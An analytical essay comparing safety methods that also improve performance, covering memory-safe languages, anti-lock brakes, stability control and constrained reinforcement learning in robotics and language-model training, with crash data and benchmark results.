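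In October 2024, CISA (the US cybersecurity and infrastructure agency) and the FBI went further, calling it dangerous to start new products for critical infrastructure in C or C++ when a memory-safe language was readily available. They also asked makers of existing products to publish a memory-safety plan by January 1, 2026. The revised version, CISA and FBI's *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025), exempts products whose support ends before 2030 and states that it imposes no requirement.

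The guidance could still have persuaded some software companies to act by raising the prospect of legal liability. Livesay (2025), in *CISA updates bad practices guide for product security based on stakeholder input*, reported that people in the field saw it as a possible first step towards making companies liable.

In their joint guidance of June 2025, NSA and CISA still acknowledged concerns about performance but argued that companies could overcome them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA and CISA Urge Adoption of Memory Safe Languages for Safety*. By then the agencies could cite companies' experience, and Eberly's *NSA and CISA Say Memory Safety is Now a National Priority* mentions the case studies they used.

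The companies that moved first did not need government pressure. Google's developers were writing some Rust for Android before the NSA's first guidance, and Apple's attack team had been testing designs for its tagging system since 2020. These companies seem to have acted on evidence of harm before anyone had good figures on working time. Government advice may have mattered more to companies that sell to public agencies or run infrastructure, but the agencies' documents don't show how many of these companies changed their plans.

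### Separating the language from the team

Google could use its existing records to compare changes that the same developer made in Rust and in C++, to components of similar age, and see whether the fourfold difference in rollbacks remains. That would control for differences between developers, but they might still have chosen Rust for the easier jobs.

A randomized trial would address both problems. Several companies would list components they were about to write, train the teams in both languages and randomly assign each team a language. They would record every hour of work for two or three years, including the time spent getting code to compile, reviewing it and fixing it. Outside testers would then spend equal time searching each component for flaws, so that neither language looked safer only because testers had examined its code less.

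The trial would need many components, not just many changes. Suppose 2% of C++ changes and 0.5% of Rust changes led to rollbacks (invented rates, since Google gives only the ratio). If the changes were independent, testing about 860 in each language would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But changes by one team to one component tend to succeed or fail together, so a trial with only four components could easily credit a language for its team's skill. The companies should also count training hours separately, because they pay for training once per programmer, while any savings on review and repairs continue as long as the code is in use.

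## Whether a method adopted for performance still protects people: driver aids in cars

Google chose Rust to make Android safer and then found that it also saved time. Anti-lock brakes (ABS), by contrast, spread through American cars because buyers liked them. Carmakers were fitting them to more than half of new cars by 1994, though no law required it. Researchers had enough crash data to study how many lives ABS saved only after it had become common, and they found that it saved almost none. Making a safety method improve the product can therefore help it sell, but the method may still protect people much less than buyers expect.

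### Can a skilled driver outbrake ABS?

Some drivers disliked ABS because they thought an expert could stop faster without it. In *Car magazine test results*, a post on a forum for Saab owners, Jeff S. (2002) recalled a test in which a professional stopped sooner on dry roads with ordinary brakes, because the driver could adjust them better and faster than the computer. Hagerty's *Here’s why you can’t out-brake ABS* argues against this belief, but a reader replied that some racing drivers and truckers had consistently beaten ABS in magazine tests. But according to WardsAuto's *Stomping ABS*, driving instructors admitted that ABS let even average drivers brake at the edge of locking the wheels, perhaps the hardest skill in driving.

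An expert driver controls all four brakes with one pedal, so if one wheel is on a slippery patch, the driver has to ease all the brakes to keep it from locking. ABS can ease the brake on that wheel alone.

Forkenbrock, Flick and Garrott (1999), in *A Comprehensive Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Test Track Performance Evaluation*, compared the two methods for NHTSA, the agency behind the truck rules. A professional test driver with 17 years' experience drove nine vehicles from model years 1993 to 1997. With ABS on, the driver simply stamped on the pedal, three times for each test. With ABS off, the driver had six attempts to find the shortest stop by careful pedal work, and could lock no more than one wheel on each axle. On grass and gravel the driver stamped on the pedal in both cases. These are the average differences between the best stops:

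| Surface | ABS compared with | Lightly loaded | Fully loaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry concrete | The expert's best effort | 9.8% shorter | 12.7% shorter |
| Wet asphalt | The expert's best effort | 11.4% shorter | 17.2% shorter |
| Wet polished concrete | The expert's best effort | 16.7% shorter | 23.1% shorter |
| Dry asphalt, in a curve | The expert's best effort | 11.9% shorter | 19.5% shorter |
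| Grass | Stamping on the pedal without ABS | 7.1% longer | 6.9% shorter |
| Loose gravel | Stamping on the pedal without ABS | 30.0% longer | 24.6% longer |

The expert driver did occasionally stop sooner without ABS. One lightly loaded vehicle stopped 4.9% sooner without it on wet asphalt. Another, also lightly loaded, travelled 22.5% farther with ABS during a hard stop in a curve. Its ABS kept the brake pressure very low for the first few seconds.

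Other expert drivers also needed more distance to stop without ABS. In *Brake Testing Methodology Study*, Johnston, Tijerina and colleagues (1999) had three professional drivers make 648 stops from 100 km/h in three cars. Their best stops averaged 54 meters without ABS and 50 with it on dry asphalt, and 66 and 55 meters on wet asphalt. The drivers were not allowed to lock any wheel, which may have lengthened their stops a little. ABS shortened stops by about 10 meters in a Lincoln Town Car but only 2 in a Ford Taurus, so good drivers who had tried only a car like the Taurus could reasonably have thought they braked almost as well as ABS.

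The belief may have been truer of earlier systems. *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) reports that in tests NHTSA ran between 1988 and 1991 on 14 vehicles with four-wheel ABS, panic stops on dry concrete were typically only 5% shorter with ABS than with locked wheels. Locked wheels brake less hard than wheels just short of locking, so an expert who avoided locking them might have matched those systems on a dry road.

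An expert who can brake better than ABS on a test track knows in advance when to brake, but drivers on the road usually don't. When NHTSA put drivers through realistic emergencies on a test track, ABS significantly reduced crashes on wet pavement.

Gravel is the clear exception, because cars with ABS need more distance to stop on it. Locked wheels dig in and push up a pile of stones that helps stop the car, but ABS keeps the wheels turning, so they roll over the stones. ABS could let the wheels slip more on such surfaces, but the driver would lose some ability to steer. Forkenbrock and colleagues call the longer stops a compromise in the design.

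### How ABS spread through car fleets

ABS sold poorly at first, even though it was effective. Chrysler offered a four-wheel system called Sure-Brake for $351.50 on its 1971 Imperial, which cost just over $6,000. A magazine test found that it cut stopping distances on slippery surfaces by 40%. According to Hagerty's *Anti-lock Brakes*, probably fewer than 5% of Imperials had it, and Chrysler dropped it after 1973. Price can't fully explain the low sales, because the stereo with a tape player cost more. Hagerty suspects that Chrysler and its dealers failed to explain the benefits.

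The modern version of ABS sold much better. It became standard on some BMW, Lincoln and Mercedes cars in 1985, and on most General Motors cars in 1991 and 1992. From 1994 onwards, at least 55% of new American cars had it each year. Kahane and Dang cite estimates that the amount ABS added to the price of a car fell from about $598 in 1988–90 (in 2002 dollars) to about $382 by the mid-2000s (in 2006 dollars).

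ABS spread without a safety rule requiring it on cars. Congress told NHTSA in 1991 to consider such a rule, but in 1996 the agency put it off indefinitely because crash data showed no significant net benefit. According to Kahane and Dang, the consensus by the early 2000s was to leave ABS to the market, since many customers wanted it because it improved a car's performance, whether or not it measurably improved safety.

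Sales figures can't show how much people bought antilock brakes (ABS) for performance and how much for safety, because shorter stops feel like both. In *Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Antilock Brake Systems for Passenger Cars*, Kahane (1994) warned that many drivers thought the main purpose of ABS was to shorten stops, which he called "a serious misconception." Its main purposes are to prevent skids and keep the car steerable. Buyers reward what they think they are getting, and people who rate a chatbot's answers may similarly reward flattery.

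Demand for ABS was also limited. The share of new cars with it fell between 1999 and 2003, when several carmakers made it optional again on some models.

### Fewer crashes, but about as many deaths

Kahane's study was one of the first to examine enough crashes to measure how anti-lock brakes (ABS) affected different types of crash. With ABS, fatal collisions between vehicles on wet roads fell by 24%, and fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists fell by 27%. But fatal crashes in which a car ran off the road rose by 28%, and the overall effect was close to zero.

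Like Allen's later study of trucks, Kahane's used a control group, which consisted of collisions between vehicles on dry roads. Among cars from the last two model years before ABS became standard, there were 431 fatal run-off-road crashes and 1,021 crashes in the control group, a ratio of 0.422. Among the same models in their first two years with ABS, there were 463 and 858, a ratio of 0.540, which is 28% higher.

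The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group that insurers fund, also found a 28% increase. A 1994 Swedish study with a different mix of cars found a similar shift from hitting other vehicles to running off the road.

Kahane and Dang returned to the question with data from 1995 to 2007. They used a national record of every fatal crash to study deaths, and a national sample of police reports to study crashes in general. They again compared cars with and without ABS from the same models, matching them by calendar year. They also adjusted the fatal-crash results for air bags, which many models had gained at about the same time as ABS. Without this adjustment, they would have credited ABS with lives that air bags had saved.

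| Change in crashes with four-wheel ABS | Cars | Light trucks, including SUVs and vans |
|---|---|---|
| All fatal crashes | 1% fewer | 1% more |
| Fatal run-off-road crashes | 9% more | 6% more |
| Fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists or animals | 13% fewer | 14% fewer |
| All crashes | 6% fewer | 8% fewer |
| Collisions on wet, snowy or icy roads in which the driver was at fault | 37% fewer | 36% fewer |

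The changes in total fatal crashes could be due to chance, as could the rise in run-off-road deaths for light trucks. The other changes in the table are statistically significant. For cars, the 90% confidence interval for all fatal crashes runs from 4% fewer to 2% more, which rules out a large effect in either direction.

ABS therefore protected people, but mostly from less severe crashes. Crashes with nonfatal injuries fell by about as much as crashes overall. Kahane and Dang estimated that the damage and minor injuries ABS prevents are worth $6.0–7.6 billion a year, while the equipment costs $6.5 billion a year. On that rough estimate, ABS about pays for itself even if it saves no lives. It was a reasonable choice for buyers who wanted fewer dents and repair bills, but ABS alone did not improve their chance of surviving.

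### Pumping the pedal, or steering off the road

Researchers offered several reasons why ABS might make cars run off the road. One was that drivers misused it. Many had learned to pump the brakes on slippery roads, which weakens the braking of a car with ABS. Others took their foot off the pedal when it vibrated or made a noise. Testers had noticed this danger in 1971 with Chrysler's Sure-Brake system, which clunked four times a second, and the manual advised owners to practice.

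From 1995, NHTSA, carmakers and insurers ran a public campaign to teach drivers to keep their foot down on the brake, and the increase in fatal run-off-road crashes afterwards was 9%, compared with 28% before. Kahane and Dang found similar increases in older and newer cars, which suggests that the drop came from drivers' experience rather than better equipment. They also describe a study by Harless and Hoffer, which found that almost all of the early increase was among drivers who had been drinking. Those drivers had 64% more fatal crashes than expected in 1993–95, but the excess had disappeared by 1996–98.

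Instruction alone probably can't explain such a large drop. In *Anti-lock brake systems*, Mollenhauer, Dingus and colleagues (1997) gave drivers a four-page pamphlet on using ABS just before they drove on an icy track. These drivers used the right technique more often and stopped sooner in a straight line than drivers who had not read the pamphlet. But they stopped no sooner in curves or when they had to brake unexpectedly, which is when people are likely to run off the road.

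Another possibility is that ABS worked as designed and let frightened drivers steer off the road. When a driver brakes hard and jerks the wheel, a car with ABS turns, while a car without it locks its front tires and slides straight ahead. Forkenbrock and colleagues studied a version of this in a lane change that ended with one side of the car on a very slippery surface. Cars without ABS would have skidded straight on and never reached that surface. With ABS, five of the nine vehicles spun or went out of control in at least one run, because the maneuver needed more grip than the tires had.

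A tire uses the same grip for braking and turning. If it grips equally well in every direction and braking uses 90% of its grip, at most about 44% is left for turning, since 0.90² + 0.44² is about 1. On a wet road with half the normal grip, that is about 22% of the tire's dry-road grip. A moderate turn of the wheel can then start a slide that ABS cannot correct.

The crash data fit this explanation well. On wet, snowy or icy roads, fatal run-off-road crashes of cars rose by 34%, and fatal crashes in which a car hit a tree or other fixed object with its side rose by 85%. A car that hits a tree side-on has usually been sliding sideways. Among crashes of any severity, run-off-road crashes of cars rose by only about 1%, but side impacts with fixed objects rose by 20%. ABS may therefore have changed how cars left the road more than how often. Since the side of a car protects its occupants less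 than the front does, this could produce more deaths from about the same number of crashes.

Direct tests of drivers support it less well. NHTSA found on a test track and in a driving simulator that surprised drivers sometimes steered too sharply, but few left the road as a result. These tests may have been too mild, since researchers can't put volunteers in situations as dangerous as those that kill people.

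ABS could also make these crashes worse once a car has left the road, because it can lengthen stops on loose ground. Suppose a car with locked wheels would slide from 35 mph to a stop in 30 meters of gravel. With ABS it would need about 38 meters, so it would hit a tree 30 meters away at about 16 mph. But longer stops don't explain why cars would hit trees sideways, and on grass ABS lengthened some stops and shortened others.

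### Risk compensation

A third possibility is that drivers took more risks because they felt better protected, as Chong and Restrepo thought hockey players did in visors. The strongest version of this idea, *risk homeostasis*, is that people adjust their behavior to keep their risk at the level they are willing to accept. If so, better brakes can't reduce accidents in the long run, because drivers will use them to go faster or follow more closely.

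Aschenbrenner and Biehl, in *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*, tested this prediction on ABS before it was common. They studied a Munich taxi company that ran otherwise similar cabs with and without ABS. Over three years, the cabs with ABS had about as many accidents as the others. Observers riding as passengers found that drivers with ABS took corners more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately.

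The experiment is good evidence that some drivers use up the benefit of better brakes. But taxi drivers are unusual because they drive all day, learn exactly what their cab can do and earn more by finishing trips sooner. A private driver may brake hard enough to set off ABS only a few times in the life of a car.

A test on a closed course gave similar results. Drivers who had heard an explanation of the benefits of ABS and practiced with it drove faster and braked later than a control group that had ordinary brakes and heard no explanation. The explanation may have encouraged them to drive this way as much as the brakes did, since it came from the people running the test.

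Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, tested whether drivers on public roads compensated for having ABS by driving faster. They measured the speeds of passing cars at four sites in Ohio, filmed the license plates and used registration records to identify which cars had ABS. Cars with ABS went slightly faster on average at every site, but the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that drivers were not compensating in everyday driving.

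That conclusion is too firm. Even if ABS had no effect, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that all four sites would show faster driving with it, so the results neither establish an effect nor exclude a small one. The study also measured speed on a main road, so it could not show whether drivers with ABS took other risks, such as following more closely or taking bends faster.

A better reason to doubt that compensation was widespread is that many people in a telephone survey from the same research program did not know what ABS did or whether their own car had it. Drivers can't deliberately rely on equipment they don't know about. The crash data also contradict the strict theory that drivers offset the whole benefit, since crashes fell by 6–8% overall and at-fault collisions on slippery roads fell by more than a third.

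### Traction control and the racing bans

Traction control limits wheel slip during acceleration, as ABS does during braking. If a car is moving at 20 mph but its driven wheels are turning fast enough for 30, the tires are spinning and have lost much of their grip. The system detects this by comparing wheel speeds, then reduces the engine's power or brakes the spinning wheel. Braking one wheel also sends more of the engine's force to the wheel on the other side, which may have better grip.

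Sivinski's *Crash Prevention Effectiveness of Light-Vehicle Electronic Stability Control* (2011) describes the goal of traction control as better acceleration and cornering. Buick offered an early version in 1971.

Formula One's bans show how much driver aids improved performance. The sport banned traction control and ABS for the 1994 season because officials wanted races to depend on the driver's skill rather than expensive electronics. They allowed traction control again in 2001 because they could not reliably detect it in the teams' software, and banned it again in 2008, when every team had to use the same control computer.

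The bans are hard to reconcile with the belief that the best drivers do better without such aids. The Williams team, which had some of the best drivers in the world, raced with ABS in 1993. Racing officials needed a rule to stop teams from using aids that gave them an advantage, whereas Schelling's hockey players needed one to make them all wear helmets that might put them at a disadvantage.

### Electronic stability control

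Electronic stability control (ESC) combines parts of ABS and traction control. ABS supplies the wheel-speed sensors and the valves that control each brake separately. Traction control adds the ability to brake a wheel when the driver isn't pressing the brake pedal, and to cut engine power. ESC also measures the steering wheel's angle, the car's sideways acceleration and how fast the car is rotating. A computer uses these measurements to compare where the driver is steering with where the car is going.

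*Statistical Analysis of the Effectiveness of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) Systems* (Dang, 2007) gives the example of a car whose rear wheels start to slide right, so that the car turns too far left. ESC briefly brakes the right front wheel, which pulls the car back to the right. ABS can't do this, because it acts only when the driver brakes and only by easing the brakes.

Sivinski estimated the effect of ESC from crashes between 1997 and 2009, using only models that went from having no ESC to having it as standard. This avoided comparing people who had paid extra for ESC with people who had not. ESC reduced the chance of being in a fatal crash by 23% for cars and 20% for light trucks. It reduced fatal rollovers by 56% for cars and 74% for light trucks, counting only crashes that began with the rollover. For crashes of all severities combined, the reduction was only 5% for cars, which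 could be due to chance, and 7% for light trucks.

These figures are less exact than they look. Sivinski's estimate for cars and light trucks together is 18%, lower than the estimate for either group alone, because the mix of vehicles changed over time. Dang's earlier estimates were 14% for cars and 28% for light trucks, and the result for cars could have been due to chance. But the benefit is not in serious doubt, because studies in Japan, Sweden and the United States all found large reductions in the crashes that ESC should prevent.

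ESC also more than offset the main drawback of ABS, a 9% increase in fatal run-off-road crashes. Kahane and Dang combined that increase with the 36% reduction Dang had found for ESC (1.09 × 0.64 ≈ 0.70) and found that a car with both systems has about 30% fewer of these crashes than a car with neither.

The success of electronic stability control (ESC) is also evidence against risk homeostasis. If drivers always restored their old level of risk, they should have cancelled out the benefit of ESC as well. They may have had less chance to do so, because ESC often acts without the driver noticing, whereas drivers can easily grow bolder when they feel their brakes working better.

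### What made ESC standard

ESC saved far more lives than ABS but spread more slowly. ABS went from a few luxury models to more than half of new American cars in nine years. ESC appeared on some Mercedes cars in 1997, yet eight years later fewer than 20% of new vehicles sold in the United States had it. The added price may have put buyers off, or they may have seen no improvement worth paying for, since ESC does nothing noticeable on most trips.

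Bad publicity helped the adoption of electronic stability control (ESC) in Europe. In October 1997, a tester for the Swedish magazine *Teknikens Värld* overturned Mercedes's new A-Class, a small, tall car, while swerving as if to avoid a moose. Mercedes stopped deliveries, changed the suspension and made ESC standard on the model. The publicity had made Mercedes bear a much larger share of the loss from an unsafe car.

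The first good crash studies of electronic stability control (ESC) appeared in 2003 and 2004. In 2005 the US Congress told NHTSA to write a rule on ESC, which the agency published in April 2007. Carmakers had to fit ESC to 55% of the new vehicles covered by the rule from September 2008, and to all of them from September 2011. Many carmakers acted early, and in model year 2007, 22% of new cars and 53% of new light trucks already had ESC. The European Union required it on new car models from 2011 and on all new cars from 2014.

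The popularity of ABS made it cheaper to require ESC. ABS sold partly because it improved performance, and it saved few lives by itself, whereas ESC saved many. By model year 2005, about 60% of new cars and 90% of new light trucks already had the sensors and valves that ESC needed, so the rule added less to their cost.

### Motorcycles

ABS should help a motorcyclist more than a car driver. A car with locked front wheels slides straight on, but a motorcycle whose front wheel locks usually falls over. Many riders are so afraid of this that they brake too gently in an emergency.

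Motorcyclists have raised some of the same objections to ABS as drivers. They have argued that a skilled rider can brake better without it, that it adds cost and weight, and that it lengthens stops on dirt and gravel. The last objection is valid for both motorcycles and cars, and some motorcycles made for off-road use let the rider switch ABS off, at least on the rear wheel.

American insurance researchers have compared motorcycles of the same model with and without ABS and found that those with ABS had 20–40% fewer fatal crashes per registered motorcycle. Some of the difference may come from the riders, because ABS was often optional and people who pay extra for better brakes may be more careful in other ways. The European Union has required ABS on new motorcycle models with engines over 125cc since 2016. The United States had no such requirement then.

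### How to tell the explanations apart

The explanations for the extra run-off-road crashes make different predictions about the seconds before a crash.

| Explanation | Speed before the emergency | What the driver does | If drivers don't know they have ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong use of the pedal | The same with or without ABS | Pumps or releases the brake | More mistakes, if anything |
| Steering off the road | The same | Brakes fully and steers sharply | About the same result |
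| Risk compensation | Higher with ABS | Brakes later | The effect disappears |

Recorders that store a car's speed, braking and steering just before a crash could have tested the first two columns of predictions, but few of the relevant cars had them. Kahane and Dang noted in 2009 that cars from the early 1990s were nearing the end of their service lives, so there would never be much more data on them. Almost every newer car with ABS now also has ESC.

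A fleet experiment could test whether drivers compensate for ABS by taking more risks. A company would randomly assign drivers to vehicles with or without ABS and tell only half of each group which brakes they had. If the drivers who knew they had ABS took more risks than those who had it but hadn't been told, that would be direct evidence of compensation. Drivers could still discover ABS by braking hard, so the researchers would have to ask them at the end which brakes they thought they had.

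The experiment would have to measure speed, following distance and hard braking instead of fatal crashes. Detecting a 9% increase with 80% probability would take about 2,100 run-off-road crashes in each of two groups, far more than any company's fleet would have. Delivery companies could run the experiment with motorcycles wherever dealers sell the same model with and without ABS.

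## Whether fear of lower reward held back constrained reinforcement learning

Many drivers said openly that they thought ABS made a car brake worse, but it is much harder to find anyone who rejected *constrained reinforcement learning* because they thought it would make an AI system perform worse. This method, which limits how much harm the system may do, was still uncommon in robotics in 2024. Fear of lower reward could explain that, but so could several other things.

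### A limit on harm

An ordinary reinforcement learning *agent*, the system in training, tries to earn as much reward as it can. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. In the constrained version, each action can also have a *cost*, a number that measures harm, such as 1 for a collision. The problem is to find the policy π that

maximizes J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R(π) is the expected total reward, J_C(π) is the expected total cost and d is a limit that the designer chooses. Because the limit applies to an average, the agent can exceed it on some runs.

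Suppose a delivery robot has two routes. The fast one earns 10 and causes 0.5 collisions on average, while the slow one earns 8 and causes 0.1. The limit is 0.2. If the robot takes the fast route on a share p of its trips, it can go up to the point where

0.5p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.2

which gives p = 0.25. It then earns 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 8 = 8.5, so the limit has a performance penalty of 1.5.

Whether that is a real loss depends on how much damage a collision does. Switching from the slow route to the fast one earns 2 more units of reward and adds 0.4 collisions, which is 5 more units of reward per extra collision. If each collision does damage worth 8 units of reward, the fast route has a net value of 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 6, the mix 6.9 and the slow route 7.2. An engineer who looked only at reward would report that the limit lost 1.5 units, although it had raised the robot's net value by 0.9 and a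 stricter limit would have raised it further. If each collision does damage worth 3 units, the three net values are 8.5, 7.9 and 7.7, and the limit lowers net value by 0.6.

So at any figure above 5, the penalty appears only because the reward left out the damage. This is true when everyone's gains and losses are counted together, but if the robot hits strangers who can't claim compensation, its owner may correctly see a loss of 1.5.

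### Two ways to enforce it

In the *Lagrange method*, the agent trains on its reward minus its cost times a *multiplier*, λ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as a learned price for breaking the limit. After each round of training, the algorithm compares the average cost with the limit, d. If the cost is too high, λ rises in proportion to the excess, and if the cost is below the limit, λ falls, though never below zero.

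In the example, suppose λ starts at 0 and changes each round by the average number of collisions minus 0.2, and the robot immediately switches to whichever route scores better. At first it takes the fast route, and λ rises by 0.3 a round. The two routes score the same when λ is 5, since 10 − 0.5 × 5 and 8 − 0.1 × 5 are both 7.5. λ passes 5 after 17 rounds. After that, λ falls by 0.1 in each slow round and rises by 0.3 in each fast one, so the robot settles into one fast round for every three slow ones.

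That is the best mix, on average. But the robot broke the limit 17 times in a row before reaching it, and still breaks the limit every fourth round. Real agents change their behavior more gradually, but they can swing back and forth in a similar way.

A fixed penalty for collisions would never produce the mix of fast and slow routes. The robot always takes the fast route when the penalty is below 5 and the slow route when it is above 5. An engineer adjusting the penalty by hand would see the robot switch abruptly between them.

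*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) introduced a different method, known as CPO, which checks the limit at every update instead of waiting for a price to adjust. Each update has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate how much more reward and cost each action brings than the policy's average.
2. Use these estimates to predict the reward and cost of slightly different policies.
3. Among the policies close to the current one, choose the one with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost is within the limit.

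The new policy has to stay close to the old one because the predictions are reliable only for small changes. Suppose the robot takes the fast route on 10% of trips and can change that share by at most 10 percentage points per update. It goes to 20% and then stops at 25%. Expected collisions rise from 0.14 to 0.18 and then to the limit of 0.20, which the robot never breaks. This works only if the predictions are right. If the fast route causes 0.6 collisions instead of the estimated 0.5, the final mix causes 0.225, which is over the limit.

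### The first large test

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave researchers a common set of simulated tasks for testing such methods. Robots roll or walk around a cluttered area to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes, and incur a cost when they enter a dangerous zone or hit something they should avoid. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared five algorithms on 18 of these tasks, with a limit of 25 unsafe moments in a run of 1,000 steps. PPO and TRPO are standard algorithms that ignored the costs. These are averages relative to PPO:

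| Algorithm | Reward | Cost in excess of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with the Lagrange method | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| TRPO with the Lagrange method | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The Lagrange method removed nearly all the excess cost, but it also removed 70–76% of the reward. A four-legged robot that learned to walk well without a cost limit earned almost no reward when one was imposed. CPO kept more of the reward but often broke the limit, which Ray and colleagues attribute to errors in its approximations. Joshua Achiam, who worked on this test, was also first author on the CPO paper, so the test is unlikely to have been biased against CPO.

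An engineer who read these results in 2019 had good reason to expect a large loss of reward. But the results are weak evidence of how often safety and reward conflict in real work, because Ray and colleagues designed the tasks so that the two would conflict. They also trained each agent only three times per task and warned that better tuning might improve the results.

### What limits cost in 2026

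Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, ran a newer and much faster test. They trained seven methods that take costs into account on eight simulated tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, with ten runs of each and the same limit of 25. From their results one can compare the reward of ordinary PPO with that of the best agent that stayed within the limit:

| Task | Best safe agent, easiest level | Best safe agent, hardest level |
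|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block to a goal | Under 1% less reward | 18% less |
| Walking on six legs with some feet raised | 1% less | 99% less |
| Reaching goals among hazards | 6% less | 118% more |
| Circling a point | 10% less | 55% less |
| Reaching a target with an arm | 14% less | 39% less |
| Walking upright under a speed limit | 55% less | 65% less |
| Walking upright under a low ceiling | PPO was already within the limit | 29% less |
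| Walking a path with hazards | PPO was already within the limit | 61% less |

The penalty was small on most of the easiest tasks. The exception was the speed limit, which restricts what the task rewards. In the hardest version of the six-legged task, the robot must walk without putting down four of its feet, and no safe agent made any progress.

The agent that earned 118% more reward than PPO probably did so because PPO had learned that task badly, not because safety helps. Another method earned nearly as much while exceeding the same limit more than sevenfold.

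The table overstates how well constrained methods perform, because it uses the best method for each task, chosen after the results were known, and no method was best on every task. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), which tested practical operations research problems, also found no algorithm that was always best at both earning reward and obeying the limits. PPO with the Lagrange method was the most reliably safe in *CRAX*, staying within the limit on 96% of the tasks, but its reward was often low.

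Some of that loss came from settings that earlier developers had tuned for agents without limits, which Tomilin and colleagues used as their starting point. When they lowered a general setting that controls how far the policy can move in an update, the reward of PPO with the Lagrange method on the easiest block-pushing task rose from 25 to 81. Ordinary PPO had earned 64.5 with the original setting, but they did not retune it, so the comparison can't rule out that the limit lowers reward. Still, the result resembles Carruth's account of bounds checks and untuned compilers.

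Newer algorithms have also reduced the loss of reward, though not in every case. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports two methods that sharply cut constraint costs while keeping rewards competitive with those of an agent that had no cost limit. On two of the eight tasks, neither method found a policy that met the limit. Removing the last few violations can still lower reward. In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026), a new method had a violation rate of 0.48% on one driving task, compared with 6.56% for another safe method, but earned about 7% less reward.

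### Legged robots and the cost of tuning

Engineers who train walking robots usually put everything they want into the reward. They reward the robot for moving at the right speed and penalize it for slipping, straining its motors, hitting the ground with its body and so on. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) asked why engineers did not write more of these demands as constraints. They counted between 6 and 14 reward terms in five earlier projects, and said that tuning the weights often takes several months.

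Their own system used three reward terms and 11 constraints. Some constraints protect the robot, such as limits on the speed and force of its joints, while others only set its style of walking. To enforce them, the algorithm adds a term to the training objective that has little effect far from a limit and falls steeply as the robot approaches it. An untrained robot breaks most of its limits, so the algorithm first sets them slightly looser than the robot's current behavior requires, then tightens them until they reach their real values.

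Kim and colleagues illustrate how constraints reduce tuning with a simulated robot that hit the ground with its body, slipped and would not trot. With penalties alone, an engineer needed nine rounds of training to fix these problems. The engineer raised the penalty for body contact from 1 to 100 and then to 10,000. The engineer also raised the penalty for slipping to 10,000, but lowered it to 1,000 after the robot walked worse. Adding a penalty for the wrong gait made the robot slip slightly more again. With constraints, the engineer added three limits one at a time, and each worked on the first try.

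This is one example from people promoting the method, and a more skilled engineer might have needed fewer than nine rounds. The evidence that constraints carry over between robots is stronger. Kim and colleagues tuned a system for one four-legged robot, then applied it to another that weighed twice as much. The version with constraints followed speed commands about as well as before, while the version with only rewards did much worse. They also trained seven kinds of robot in simulation, changing only one reward weight, and took two of them outdoors onto slippery hills and stairs.

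Most of the apparent performance loss from constraints came from a difference in the formulas used to reward speed. On the original robot, the error in following speed commands was 39% larger with constraints than with rewards alone. When Kim and colleagues gave both versions the same formula, the difference shrank to 2%.

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) designed the method in *CaT* to be simple enough for other robotics engineers to adopt. It adds only a few lines of code to PPO. When the robot breaks a limit, training treats the violation as a chance that all its future rewards will end. For example, if a joint exceeds its limit by half the largest recent excess, and the maximum chance for that limit is 25%, the robot's future rewards shrink by 12.5%. The robot therefore learns that a small violation is better than a large one.

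In simulation, this method earned 15% more reward than an existing constrained method and broke the limit on joint force 0.5% of the time instead of 8%. A real robot then cleared 79% of the obstacles on a test course, again breaking the limit 0.5% of the time. With a second version, which expressed even the speed command as a constraint, the robot succeeded 91% of the time but broke the limit 1.7% of the time. Chane-Sane and colleagues did not test a robot without constraints, so their results do not measure how much constraints reduce reward. They found that the robot could not learn anything when they enforced every limit at full strength from the start.

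Both teams were persuaded mainly by the savings in engineers' time. Kim and colleagues stressed that they had fewer weights to tune and could set limits in ordinary units, such as meters per second, while Chane-Sane and colleagues stressed simplicity. Android's developers likewise found savings from Rust that a speed test alone would have missed.

### Data centers and chatbots

Companies sometimes give up performance to stay within limits. In 2018 the AI company DeepMind described a system that controlled the cooling of Google's data centers. It chose the settings it predicted would use the least energy from those that met the operators' safety limits. The engineers deliberately kept it to a narrower range than it could have used, even though this reduced the energy savings. The method is only loosely related to constrained reinforcement learning, because the limits apply to each action instead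 of an average. Google would have paid for an overheated data center itself, so it had good reason to accept smaller savings.

Researchers at Peking University applied the Lagrange method to language models in 2023 in a method they called Safe RLHF. It trains separate models to score the helpfulness and harm of each answer, then trains the language model to maximize the helpfulness score while keeping the harm score below a limit. Raters found the resulting model both more helpful and less harmful than the starting model. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the limit, because doing so would require a model trained the same way without it.

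### Why few engineers used it

The published record contains little evidence that practitioners rejected constraints because they feared losing reward, and nothing comparable to Rideout's statement about Gmail's encryption. When Ray and colleagues answered criticisms of constrained reinforcement learning in 2019, lost reward was not among them, although their own results would have supported that criticism. But engineers seldom publish their reasons for not using a method, so some may have had this fear without recording it.

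Researchers more often blame unstable training than fear of lower reward for holding back constrained reinforcement learning. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls instability "a broadly recognized challenge" even for the simplest Lagrange methods. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that most of the algorithms it tested oscillated near the constraint limit and struggled to stay safe. Chane-Sane and colleagues add that earlier methods for robots required extra neural networks and more complicated code. All three works propose a remedy, so their authors had a reason to emphasize the problem.

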